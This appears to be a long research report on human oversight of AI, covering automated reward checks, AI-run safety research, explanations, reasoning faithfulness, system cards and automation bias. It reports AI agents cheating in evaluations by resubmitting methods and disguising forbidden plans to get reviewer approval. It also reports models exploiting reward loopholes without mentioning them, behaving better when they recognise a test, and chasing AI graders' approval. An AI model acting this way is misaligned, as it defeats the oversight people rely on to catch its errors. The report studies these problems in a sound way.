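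The monitors identified cheating in 39 cases (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In others, it copied the format of a test or disguised a forbidden plan so that the reviewer would approve it. None of the methods that the researchers reported as successes came from these 39 cases. The true rate could be higher, because the monitors may have missed some cheating. The agents and the monitors that approved their code were both versions of Claude Opus 4.8, so they may have shared some blind spots. Chen and colleagues say that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

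### Replacing the rating with a check

When software can test an answer, as it can with programs, the developer can base the reward on the test instead of the trainer's impression. For the bank's chatbot, a short script could compare any deadline in a reply with the one in the fee schedule. It would catch the 60-day error every time, even when a tired trainer would miss it.

In Wen and colleagues' main programming experiment, the reward was an automatic check that used only two simple tests, and the model learned to write programs that passed simple tests. When they used the true reward, which required passing the whole set of tests, the model wrote more correct programs and the evaluators judged them more accurately. This is direct evidence that automatic checks help, but somebody still has to decide which tests are enough, because a gap in the tests can mislead a model as badly as a gap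 in a trainer's knowledge.

A check also rewards only what it measures. In the reading task, the true reward depended only on choosing the right option. The model chose correctly more often, but its explanations were generally unconvincing, and many evaluators said they were unsure. Similarly, a customer who gets a correct deadline with a bad explanation has no good reason to believe the date. Qualities such as tact or balance are hard to write any test for.

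### From judging answers to writing rules

For qualities that software cannot test, people can write principles and have an AI model rate answers by them. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced this approach at Anthropic in *Constitutional AI*. A model first criticised and rewrote its own answers according to a short list of principles, and the researchers trained it on the rewritten versions. Then a model compared pairs of answers by the same principles, and its choices replaced human ratings of harmlessness in training the reward model, though people still rated helpfulness. Crowdworkers found the resulting chatbot less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than one trained on human ratings alone.

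Because a principle applies to every answer and a rating applies to only one, a person who writes a principle can influence the model much more than a rater can, and so can her mistakes. The effect depends heavily on how the AI judge interprets the principle's wording.

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the wording matters in a related task, which was to train small classifiers to detect hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. Six crowdworkers labelled 5,000 comments, of which 3,800 were used for training and the rest for testing. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 labelled almost 26,000.

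The 3,800 human labels cost $316, and the whole set of AI labels cost $28, plus about $6 for filtering out irrelevant comments. Classifiers trained on the AI labels did better in three of four comparisons. In one of these, they scored 0.771 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives equal weight to hostile and other comments, compared with 0.726 for classifiers trained on the human labels. Most of this advantage came from the larger number of AI labels. With 3,800 labels from each source, the classifiers performed about equally well on three of the four base models, and the AI labels clearly did better only on the fourth.

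GPT-5.2 performed best with instructions the researchers had written for people. In a pilot, human annotators given a single question about hostility had agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict. Hakimi and colleagues therefore asked separately whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed these groups negatively. Splitting the question also helped GPT-5.2. With a single question, it marked 30.2% of comments as hostile, including 62% of those about welfare and economic competition. With two questions, these figures fell to 21.8% and 34%. The people who found a workable definition probably contributed more to the result than they could have by labelling a few thousand more comments.

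But no version of the instructions stopped the AI judges from marking too many comments about border control as hostile. GPT-5.2 marked these comments as hostile 49 percentage points more often than the human annotators did, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 did so 55 points more often. The human majority's label always counted as correct, so some of these disagreements could be the annotators' mistakes. But an outside expert agreed with the majority on 88% of a sample, so such mistakes are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

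Errors made by the trained classifiers are a more serious problem for human oversight. Platforms often send people only the comments about which a classifier is uncertain. Suppose that a platform reviews everything below 90% confidence. Reviewers would then never see the following share of the classifier's mistakes:

| Source of the training labels | Mistakes made with over 90% confidence |
|---|---|
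| Crowdworkers | 2–14% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11–30% |
| Qwen3.5 | 21–39% |

The ranges cover the four base models. A classifier trained on AI labels can make fewer mistakes overall while more of them never reach its human reviewers. A platform could reduce this risk by also sending reviewers a random sample of confident decisions.

A model can also learn to seek an AI judge's approval, as happened with Wen and colleagues' evaluators. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one reviewer's impression and doesn't establish how OpenAI trained the model, but it is what one would expect if a developer relied heavily on AI graders.

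### Research with a score and research without one

Safety research is a demanding test of AI judgement because the researchers decide how to train the next model. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the AI agents did very well when they had a score to improve. Each team of five agents worked on one of ten failures, such as deception, flattery or inventing facts, in models of about 2 to 7 billion parameters. An agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and received its scores, then repeated these steps for up to 48 hours.

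For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that goes from 40% to 70% has closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares across three to five benchmarks. If a method closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, its ordinary average is 33%, but its geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore could not succeed by improving one measure and ignoring the others. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly damaged general abilities, and tested the results on a benchmark the agents never saw, where the leading method beat the untrained model for all ten failures.

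For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Running five agents for that long at $4 an hour each would cost about $130 in model fees, compared with $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest, because the people could not see results and revise their ideas, while the AI's figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. A fairer test would let the researchers revise their ideas too. On three of the seven failures, every human idea either scored zero or did too much damage to general abilities. The unequal conditions less easily explain why 30 runs that began from a human idea did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction.

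*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) found a similar pattern in general AI research. Each model was given a fixed problem, designed experiments for another agent to run, and decided what to try next. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human attempts with less than half the computing power for experiments (an estimated 2.3-fold advantage, 95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and at about a thirtieth of the cost per run.

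Models have done much worse at choosing which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models preferred the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and four researchers scored each one, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test contained 92 pairs of proposals on which researchers were confident and the scores differed clearly. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of pairs, while another researcher would agree on an estimated 77%.

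Guessing on 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from chance. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. This suggests that the rapid progress on measurable tasks has not carried over to this one.

The human standard is uncertain too. Before discussion, the researchers' estimated agreement was 53%. It rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues kept only the confident judgements made after discussion, and to 77% when they also required a clear difference in scores. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that people had only about ten minutes per proposal and that the model could not search the web. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the test measures agreement with experts but can't show whether the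 experts picked the better research.

A mistake in judging research can affect every later step. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure that requires no sabotage by an AI system. Safety research includes vague questions whose answers are hard to check, and AI agents could produce convincing work on them with systematic errors that neither the agents nor human reviewers notice. The developer would then wrongly conclude that its next model was safe and have a reason to stop working on the problem, which it would not have after a failed benchmark.

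### What people still supply

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic describe a smaller but still important role for people. They propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, AI agents search for methods that improve the scores, and people then refine the most promising methods. People have to keep revisiting the benchmarks, because tasks that challenge one model become too easy for the next. In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) argues that people still have to decide which measures are worth improving, and why.

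Human judgement also remains the reference for tasks without an objective test. Baig and colleagues state that they have to use it as the ground truth for the tasks that are hardest to verify. Their method suggests that developers should collect such judgements differently from ordinary ratings. Developers could ask fewer people, give them time to discuss disagreements, and keep only the answers they are confident in. That would work badly for questions on which the public legitimately disagrees.

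Human trainers may need to give far fewer routine ratings. In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an unfinished version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had roughly 2,400 examples that brought the unfinished model to 65% on an AI-run safety audit. The released version, after Anthropic's full safety training, scored 72%. Meta used more than 1.4 million human comparisons to train its 2023 model, Llama 2-Chat. However, the unfinished Opus model had already received some safety training, and the audit covered only the ten failures that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix.

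The agents can't work on a failure that is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. Somebody has to notice it first, and a trainer who reads unusual answers is well placed to do so. Chen and colleagues suggest building software that could turn a few examples of a new failure into a full test. With that software, one trainer's report could change a model far more than her ratings do, if the developer gave her a way to send it.

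## Do explanations help people see what is wrong with an AI system?

An explainer's job may be to explain a single output to the person using it, such as a clerk at the bank who wonders whether the chatbot's 60-day deadline is right. It may also be to explain a whole system to the people who decide about it, such as a release committee. These jobs need different information, because a clerk can't do much with a model's average error rate and a committee learns little from the reasons behind one answer.

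### What a product can show beside an answer

Most experiments on single outputs have tested one or more of these four kinds of explanation:

| Kind | What the user sees | What it might help her check |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted inputs | The words or facts that most influenced the output | Whether the system relied on something irrelevant |
| Example cases | Similar earlier cases and their outcomes | Whether the comparison is fair |
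| Stated confidence | A score such as 63%, or a phrase such as "I'm not sure" | Which answers to look at first |
| Written reasoning | An argument for the answer, or the steps a model wrote before it | Individual facts and steps |

People hope that a bad explanation will help users notice a bad answer. For example, if a system labels a beer review positive and highlights "flat and sour" as its reason, the reader should suspect that the label is wrong.

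### More agreement, right or wrong

Early studies seemed to show that explanations help, because people made better decisions when an AI system's recommendations came with them. But *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that the AI in those studies was far more accurate than the people. In one study, people detected fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy alone and 75% with AI help, while the AI alone reached 87%. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have raised their scores.

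Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. The explanation was a set of highlighted phrases for reviews and a short argument written by a person for logic questions. Participants earned a bonus for accuracy and learned after each answer whether they had been right.

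On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when highlights were added. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any task. Explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right, but on beer reviews and logic questions they made people less accurate when it was wrong. Book reviews were an exception, possibly because the AI's mistakes there were easy to see and people learned to rely on it less. Highlights chosen by a person instead of software did not significantly help either.

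Simple arithmetic shows why average accuracy can hide this problem. If there are only two possible answers and the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, then

change in accuracy = a × (rise in acceptance of right advice) − (1 − a) × (rise in acceptance of wrong advice)

Suppose an explanation makes people accept an AI's advice 10 percentage points more often, whether the advice is right or wrong. If the AI is right 84% of the time, their accuracy rises by 8.4 − 1.6 = 6.8 points, even though they miss more of its mistakes. Researchers therefore have to look separately at the cases where the AI is wrong to find out whether an explanation helps people oversee it.

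In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) showed some participants an entire model rather than just highlights. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with help from a formula that used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some saw how the formula worked, including the $350,000 it added for each bathroom, while others saw only the price it predicted. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions.

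People who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing what it would predict. Near the end, participants saw a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, which the formula priced far too high. In the first experiment, people who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who could not. They seem to have overlooked the odd layout because they had so much else to read. When the researchers added a note pointing out the layout, the difference essentially disappeared.

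A person can understand a model well and still miss its mistakes. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) uses "simulatability" to mean that an explanation helps people predict what a model will do, and "verifiability" to mean that it helps them judge whether a particular answer is correct.

### When checking becomes cheap

People may accept wrong advice because checking it takes too much work. In many experiments, reading and testing the explanation takes about as long as doing the task alone. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) predicted that explanations would help if they made checking much easier than doing the task.

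Five studies with 731 people tested whether explanations help people see when an AI is wrong, using mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people saw only the suggestion, while others also saw a highlighted path to the exit. Whenever the AI was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall.

On small and medium mazes, the highlighted path did not clearly change how often people accepted a wrong exit. On the largest mazes, which are tedious to solve by hand, people shown the path accepted fewer wrong exits. A path written out in words ("left, up, right") worked no better than suggesting an exit without a path, since people had to trace it step by step. In a small exploratory test, the path changed colour after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong exit.

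People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one. A simplified version of the argument is that checking is worthwhile only if

(1 − a) × v > c

where *a* is the AI's accuracy, *v* is what the person gains by replacing a wrong answer with the right one, and *c* is the cost of checking. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, a 50-cent bonus justifies up to 10 cents' worth of effort on each maze. If the AI were right 99% of the time, it would justify only half a cent's worth. Explanations therefore need to become easier to check as systems improve, or people will have good reason to stop checking.

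Fok and Weld (2023) argue more generally in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. They compare this to a class of computing problems whose solutions can take an enormous search to find but are quick to check. For example, it may be hard to colour a large map with three colours so that no neighbours match, but anyone can check a finished map by looking at each border.

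Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation let the person verify the AI's recommendation. In the five cases where it did, the person and AI together did better than either alone. The team also did better in three other cases, but it might have done as well with only the AI's recommendation and confidence. In the remaining 21 cases, the explanation did not allow verification, and the team did not outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. Fok and Weld classified the studies after the results were known, so this pattern is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

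The condition also explains why highlights so often fail to help. A court's software may highlight a defendant's age and earlier arrests, but the judge cannot tell from either one whether he will offend again. If the bank's chatbot displays the line of the fee schedule that gives the deadline, the clerk can check the answer against it in seconds, which a fluent paragraph on why customers need 60 days would not let her do.

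### Explanations from language models

Language models usually give reasons for their answers without being asked, so users see explanations all the time. Three recent experiments tested how these explanations affect people's judgement.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) gave 308 people difficult yes-or-no questions and answers from a fictional model. The study varied whether an answer was right, whether it had an explanation and whether it had links to sources. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) asked 162 people to check facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about wildlife. One group had the full article, another had three passages picked by a search tool, and a third had only an AI-written explanation. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and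 Kambhampati, 2026) asked people to judge answers to science and mathematics problems that most of them could not solve. They were split into five groups of 25, and each group saw either a different kind of explanation or none.

| Task | What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions | Answer only | 67% | 78% |
| | Answer and explanation | 78% | 83% |
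| | Answer and sources | 73% | 68% |
| | Answer, explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |
| Facts from articles | Answer and full article | about 91% | about 26% |
| | Answer and three passages | about 84% | about 19% |
| | Answer and explanation | about 98% | about 60% |
| Exam problems | Answer only | 60% | 54% |
| | Answer and an argument for it | 74% | 58% |
| | Answer and the model's reasoning | 75% | 54% |
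| | Answer and a summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| | Answer and arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

The percentages for the article task are calculated from the published averages, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. In the first task, people without any help accepted more wrong answers than right ones because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people get wrong.

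The older pattern mostly holds. One-sided explanations made people accept more right answers in all three experiments, and more wrong answers too. The effect looks largest in the article task, but the people who saw explanations there did not have the article, so part of the difference comes from losing the source. The researchers also told them that a different AI would check each answer, but had instructed that AI to justify the answer. Average accuracy in the three groups was 86%, 83% and 81%. The differences were not statistically significant, even though the third group missed far more errors.

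In Palod and colleagues' study, people judging answers to exam problems accepted 54% of the wrong ones with or without a reasoning trace (the steps a model writes before its answer), and their overall accuracy was higher with one. These results are milder than the abstract's claim that traces increase acceptance whether or not the answer is correct. People accepted the smallest share of wrong answers when shown arguments for and against the answer. However, each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a difference of seven points could easily be due to chance.

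Sources helped in the first experiment, as the verification condition predicts, but people still accepted two-thirds of the wrong answers that came with sources. One reason is that 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. When people opened one, they answered correctly in 37% of the cases where the model was wrong, compared with 24% when they ignored the links, though people who click may also be more careful in other ways. Explanations with an obvious contradiction also helped. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers that had such explanations, compared with 83% of those that had consistent ones.

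A source can also mislead someone who does read it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians in dermatology 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw an AI system's answer and its citations, judged whether the citations supported it, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers but replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones.

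The harmful changes happened mostly when a citation seemed to support the AI's mistake. When a physician had been right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases where no citation seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 where one did. Chanda and colleagues did not assign the citations at random, so harder questions may account for part of this gap. Still, readers can use a citation to verify an answer only if they can tell whether it supports that answer, and here even specialists often could not.

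Stated confidence has the more modest purpose of directing the reader's attention. Studies reviewed in *PaperTrail* (2026) found that some signs of uncertainty reduced acceptance of wrong answers or helped users catch errors. Other signs slowed users down without reliably helping them accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Confidence scores also have to be accurate. Bansal and colleagues had to correct their review classifier's scores before showing them to anyone, because the scores did not match how often the classifier was right.

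### Whether the explanation is true of the system

An explanation can help someone check an answer even if it doesn't accurately describe how the system produced that answer. For example, a person can check that a highlighted path leads out of a maze without knowing how the AI found it. Accuracy matters when people want to know how the system will behave in other cases. A bank that wants to know whether its lending model penalises people for their postcode cannot find out from a persuasive refusal letter that mentions only income.

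Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer by altering the question or the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. In one early study, described in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026), researchers suggested a wrong answer in the question or reordered the answer options. The models' answers changed, but their written reasoning didn't mention the suggestion or the reordering. Other researchers insert a mistake into the written steps. If the final answer stays the same, the model probably did not depend on those steps.

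In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the first method to reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

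Researchers trained models on tasks with a deliberate loophole that rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to use the loophole almost every time, but in five of the six tasks they mentioned it in their reasoning in less than 2% of cases. Someone who read only the reasoning would have missed nearly all of the cheating in those five tasks.

Both models date from early 2025, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones. Reasoning models also seem better than earlier models. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), Chua and Evans found that reasoning models mentioned such influences much more often than ordinary models did. They suggest that training explains the difference. Developers rewarded DeepSeek R1 mainly for correct answers, whatever the reasoning looked like, but trained ordinary models to produce whole responses that a reward model scored highly,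 and people may prefer tidy reasoning to reasoning that openly shows confusion. However, *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that Chua and Evans tested only one type of hint on one benchmark, and cites later work in which models that seemed faithful still left out key factors.

The bank could run a similar test on its own system. *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a method of changing the factors a model presents as decisive and running the model again. If the stated reason for a refusal is low income, the bank can raise the income in a copy of the application. If the model still refuses the application, the stated reason was at best incomplete.

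Users cannot easily tell a true account of an AI's reasoning from an invented one. Palod and colleagues asked people whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. People said yes for 57% of the reasoning traces, which came from the model that gave the answer, and for 83% of the one-sided arguments, which a different model had written afterwards. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic generally show users a summary of the reasoning instead of the full text, and the summary can leave out further information.

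Language models can also introduce errors when they put technical explanations into plain words. In *A Two-Stage LLM Framework for Accessible and Verified XAI Explanations* (2026), between 59% and 78% of these plain-language explanations were accurate, depending on the model. Adding a second model as a checker raised accuracy to 95% in the best pairing, which blocked 164 of 209 faulty explanations.

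### An explainer that argues better than its reader

Current models can be more persuasive than expert humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, exchanged messages with a human or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised agreement by 8.3 percentage points compared with a chat about something else. The AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising real donations.

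The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it gives. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

None of these conversations was about the AI's own mistakes. But a system that can out-argue a champion debater on public policy can probably argue convincingly for a wrong refund deadline, especially to someone who can't look it up. Shorter explanations might reduce this risk, though Hackenburg and colleagues did not test that on people checking an AI's work.

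### Explaining a whole system

Release committees, regulators and business customers need to know how a system behaves across many cases, and the main document that tells them is the system card. It developed from the "model card", a short statement of a model's intended uses and its performance for different groups, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. Cards for leading models can now exceed a hundred pages. They usually describe the training data in general terms and report tests of the model's abilities, its responses to harmful requests, and its potential to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Many also report tests for deception and explain why the developer considers the model safe enough to release.

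The developer's staff write the card, sometimes with contributions from outside testers. They choose most of the tests and decide how much detail to publish. Readers seldom learn exactly what data the model was trained on or how much computing power it took, and they usually cannot repeat the tests. The card may also arrive late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

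Interpretability researchers, who study a model's internal workings, can add evidence that ordinary tests cannot provide. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) reports that the model behaved well in safety tests but sometimes remarked that a scenario looked like a test. Researchers found patterns of internal activity associated with recognising artificial scenarios, and some of these patterns had grown stronger during training. When the researchers suppressed the patterns, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests.

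This suggested that some of the model's good behaviour depended on it recognising that it was being tested, which a committee could not have learned from the test scores alone. Anthropic still judged the model better behaved than its predecessors and released it. The method also has limits, because suppressing internal activity can disturb a model in other ways and researchers may not find every relevant pattern, as the failure of Wen and colleagues' probe suggests.

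The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, measures how much developers disclose overall. It scores each company on 100 indicators that cover how the company builds a model, what the model can do and how people use it.

| Edition | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | 37 |
| May 2024 | 58 |
| December 2025 | about 40 |

In the 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The researchers changed both the indicators and the set of companies that year, so the fall in the average does not reflect changes in disclosure alone. But some companies' scores also fell sharply, including Meta's, from 60 to 31, and Mistral's, from 55 to 18. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and the effects of their models after release. The index rewards disclosure, so a company that publishes thorough evidence could score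 well even if that evidence shows its model is unsafe.

### What an affected person can demand

Someone refused a loan or a phone contract may never see the system that assessed her. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice explained what this phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a case in which a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her credit too poor.

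The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her personal data to reach that result. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so handing over a complex formula is not enough. It may be acceptable to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a company objects that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the competing interests.

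Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people the right to ask the deployer of an AI system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions based on the output of most of the systems that the Act lists as high-risk, including those for credit scoring and recruitment. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

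The court's phrase "actually applied" suggests that a plausible justification written afterwards would not be enough, so a deployer that only asks a chatbot to explain a refusal may not meet the standard. An explanation of how different data would have changed the result also gives the person something to check. If she learns that she would have been approved without two missed payments in 2024, she can check her bank statements and challenge a mistake. She still cannot tell whether the system treats missed payments too harshly or refuses people like her more often than others, because that requires data on many applicants.

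## Do people who review an AI's advice correct its mistakes?

Many professionals now see an AI system's recommendation before they make a decision. A radiologist sees a suggested diagnosis, a recruiter a ranking of applicants, and a caseworker a score for a child's risk of harm. The professional makes the final decision, but to correct the system's mistakes she has to reject wrong recommendations without also rejecting many right ones.

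### Why reviewers miss mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows that it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces the concept to aviation research. The review's clearest measurement of the bias comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. The radiologists were shown suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct, to build trust, and made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

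Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 80% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better when the suggestion was wrong, but still gave the correct rating only 46% of the time, compared with 82% when it was right.

Anchoring is a related problem. People who see an answer before forming their own tend to start from it and adjust too little. A caseworker who would have scored a family's risk at 4 out of 10 may settle on 6 after seeing the software's 8, even if she reads the whole file. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) adds that people may then look for evidence that confirms the first answer.

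Attention also fades when mistakes are rare. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) applied this finding to people who supervise automated factories and aircraft. She wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot pay attention to a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

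Bainbridge's main irony is that designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then rely on people to step in when the automation fails. Handling a failure takes more skill than normal operation, but operators lose skills they rarely use. If the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator also has no good way to tell which of the computer's decisions to accept. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" and concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

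### When review removes more errors than it adds

Review can make results worse, because a reviewer sometimes replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Whether it helps depends on three quantities:

- *p* is the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong.
- *d* is the share of those wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects.
- *f* is the share of right outputs that she wrongly overrides.

After review, the share of wrong results is

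p × (1 − d) + (1 − p) × f

The first term is the AI's errors that she missed, and the second is the errors that she added. The total is smaller than *p* only if

p × d > (1 − p) × f

which is the same as p > f / (d + f). Suppose a reviewer catches half of the AI's errors and wrongly overrides just 2% of its right answers. Her break-even point is 0.02 / 0.52, or about 3.8%. The table shows what happens in 1,000 cases.

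| AI's error rate | Errors before review | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 5 | about 20 | about 25 |
| 3.8% | 38 | 19 | 19 | 38 |
| 10% | 100 | 50 | 18 | 68 |

The same careful reviewer removes a third of a mediocre system's errors but more than doubles those of a very good one.

In practice, *f* can be much higher than 2%. The averages from the mammogram experiment give these estimates:

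| Radiologists | Wrong suggestions corrected (*d*) | Right suggestions overridden (*f*) | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 20% | 20% | 51% |
| Moderately experienced | 25% | 19% | 43% |
| Very experienced | 46% | 18% | 28% |

For the inexperienced group, *d* and *f* were about equal. Reviewers who reject right and wrong advice equally often can reduce errors only if the AI is wrong more than half the time. These break-even points probably overstate the problem for patients, because a rating in a neighbouring category counted as an error even if it would not have changed the treatment.

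*d* is also fixed in the formula, although Bainbridge's argument implies that *d* falls as the system improves. If the reviewer in the first example becomes less attentive and catches 20% of errors instead of 50%, her break-even point rises from 3.8% to 9.1%. Telling her to be more suspicious may not help much, because she would probably reject more right answers too.

So far, every error has counted equally. If *L* is the harm done by an AI error that review would correct, and *K* the harm done by an error that review adds, then review is worthwhile when

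p × d × L > (1 − p) × f × K

and the difference exceeds the cost of the reviewer's time. At an error rate of 1%, the reviewer corrects 5 errors and adds about 20, so review is justified if each error corrected would have done at least four times as much harm as each error added. This may well be true in screening for heart disease, where a missed case can be fatal and a false alarm may mean only an unnecessary ultrasound scan. A hospital could also let reviewers add referrals but not cancel them, so that most of the errors they add are of the cheaper kind.

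### People and AI compared with either alone

Many studies measure whether people do better with an AI's help than alone, but not whether they do better than the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that reported results for people alone, AI alone and both together. It reported the differences as Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of scores and corrects for small samples.

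| Comparison | Average difference (*g*) |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of people or AI | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |
| The same, for choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating content | +0.19 (not clearly different from zero) |

On average, people performed better with AI advice than without it, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

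One study in the collection tested different tasks with the same interface and AI accuracy. People scored 55% at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. At identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at knowing when to trust it. If so, review works best where the AI is weakest, and organisations lose this advantage as they buy better systems.

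The average doesn't imply that a hospital should remove its doctors. Where law or ethics rules out a fully automatic decision, the relevant comparison is between a doctor using AI and a doctor alone, and it favours using AI. It is also slightly unfair to compare the pair with whichever of the two turned out to perform better alone, because luck can make either one look better than it is.

The pattern has continued with generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier set. People working with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. The researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage, so the agents may have made errors that nobody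 found.

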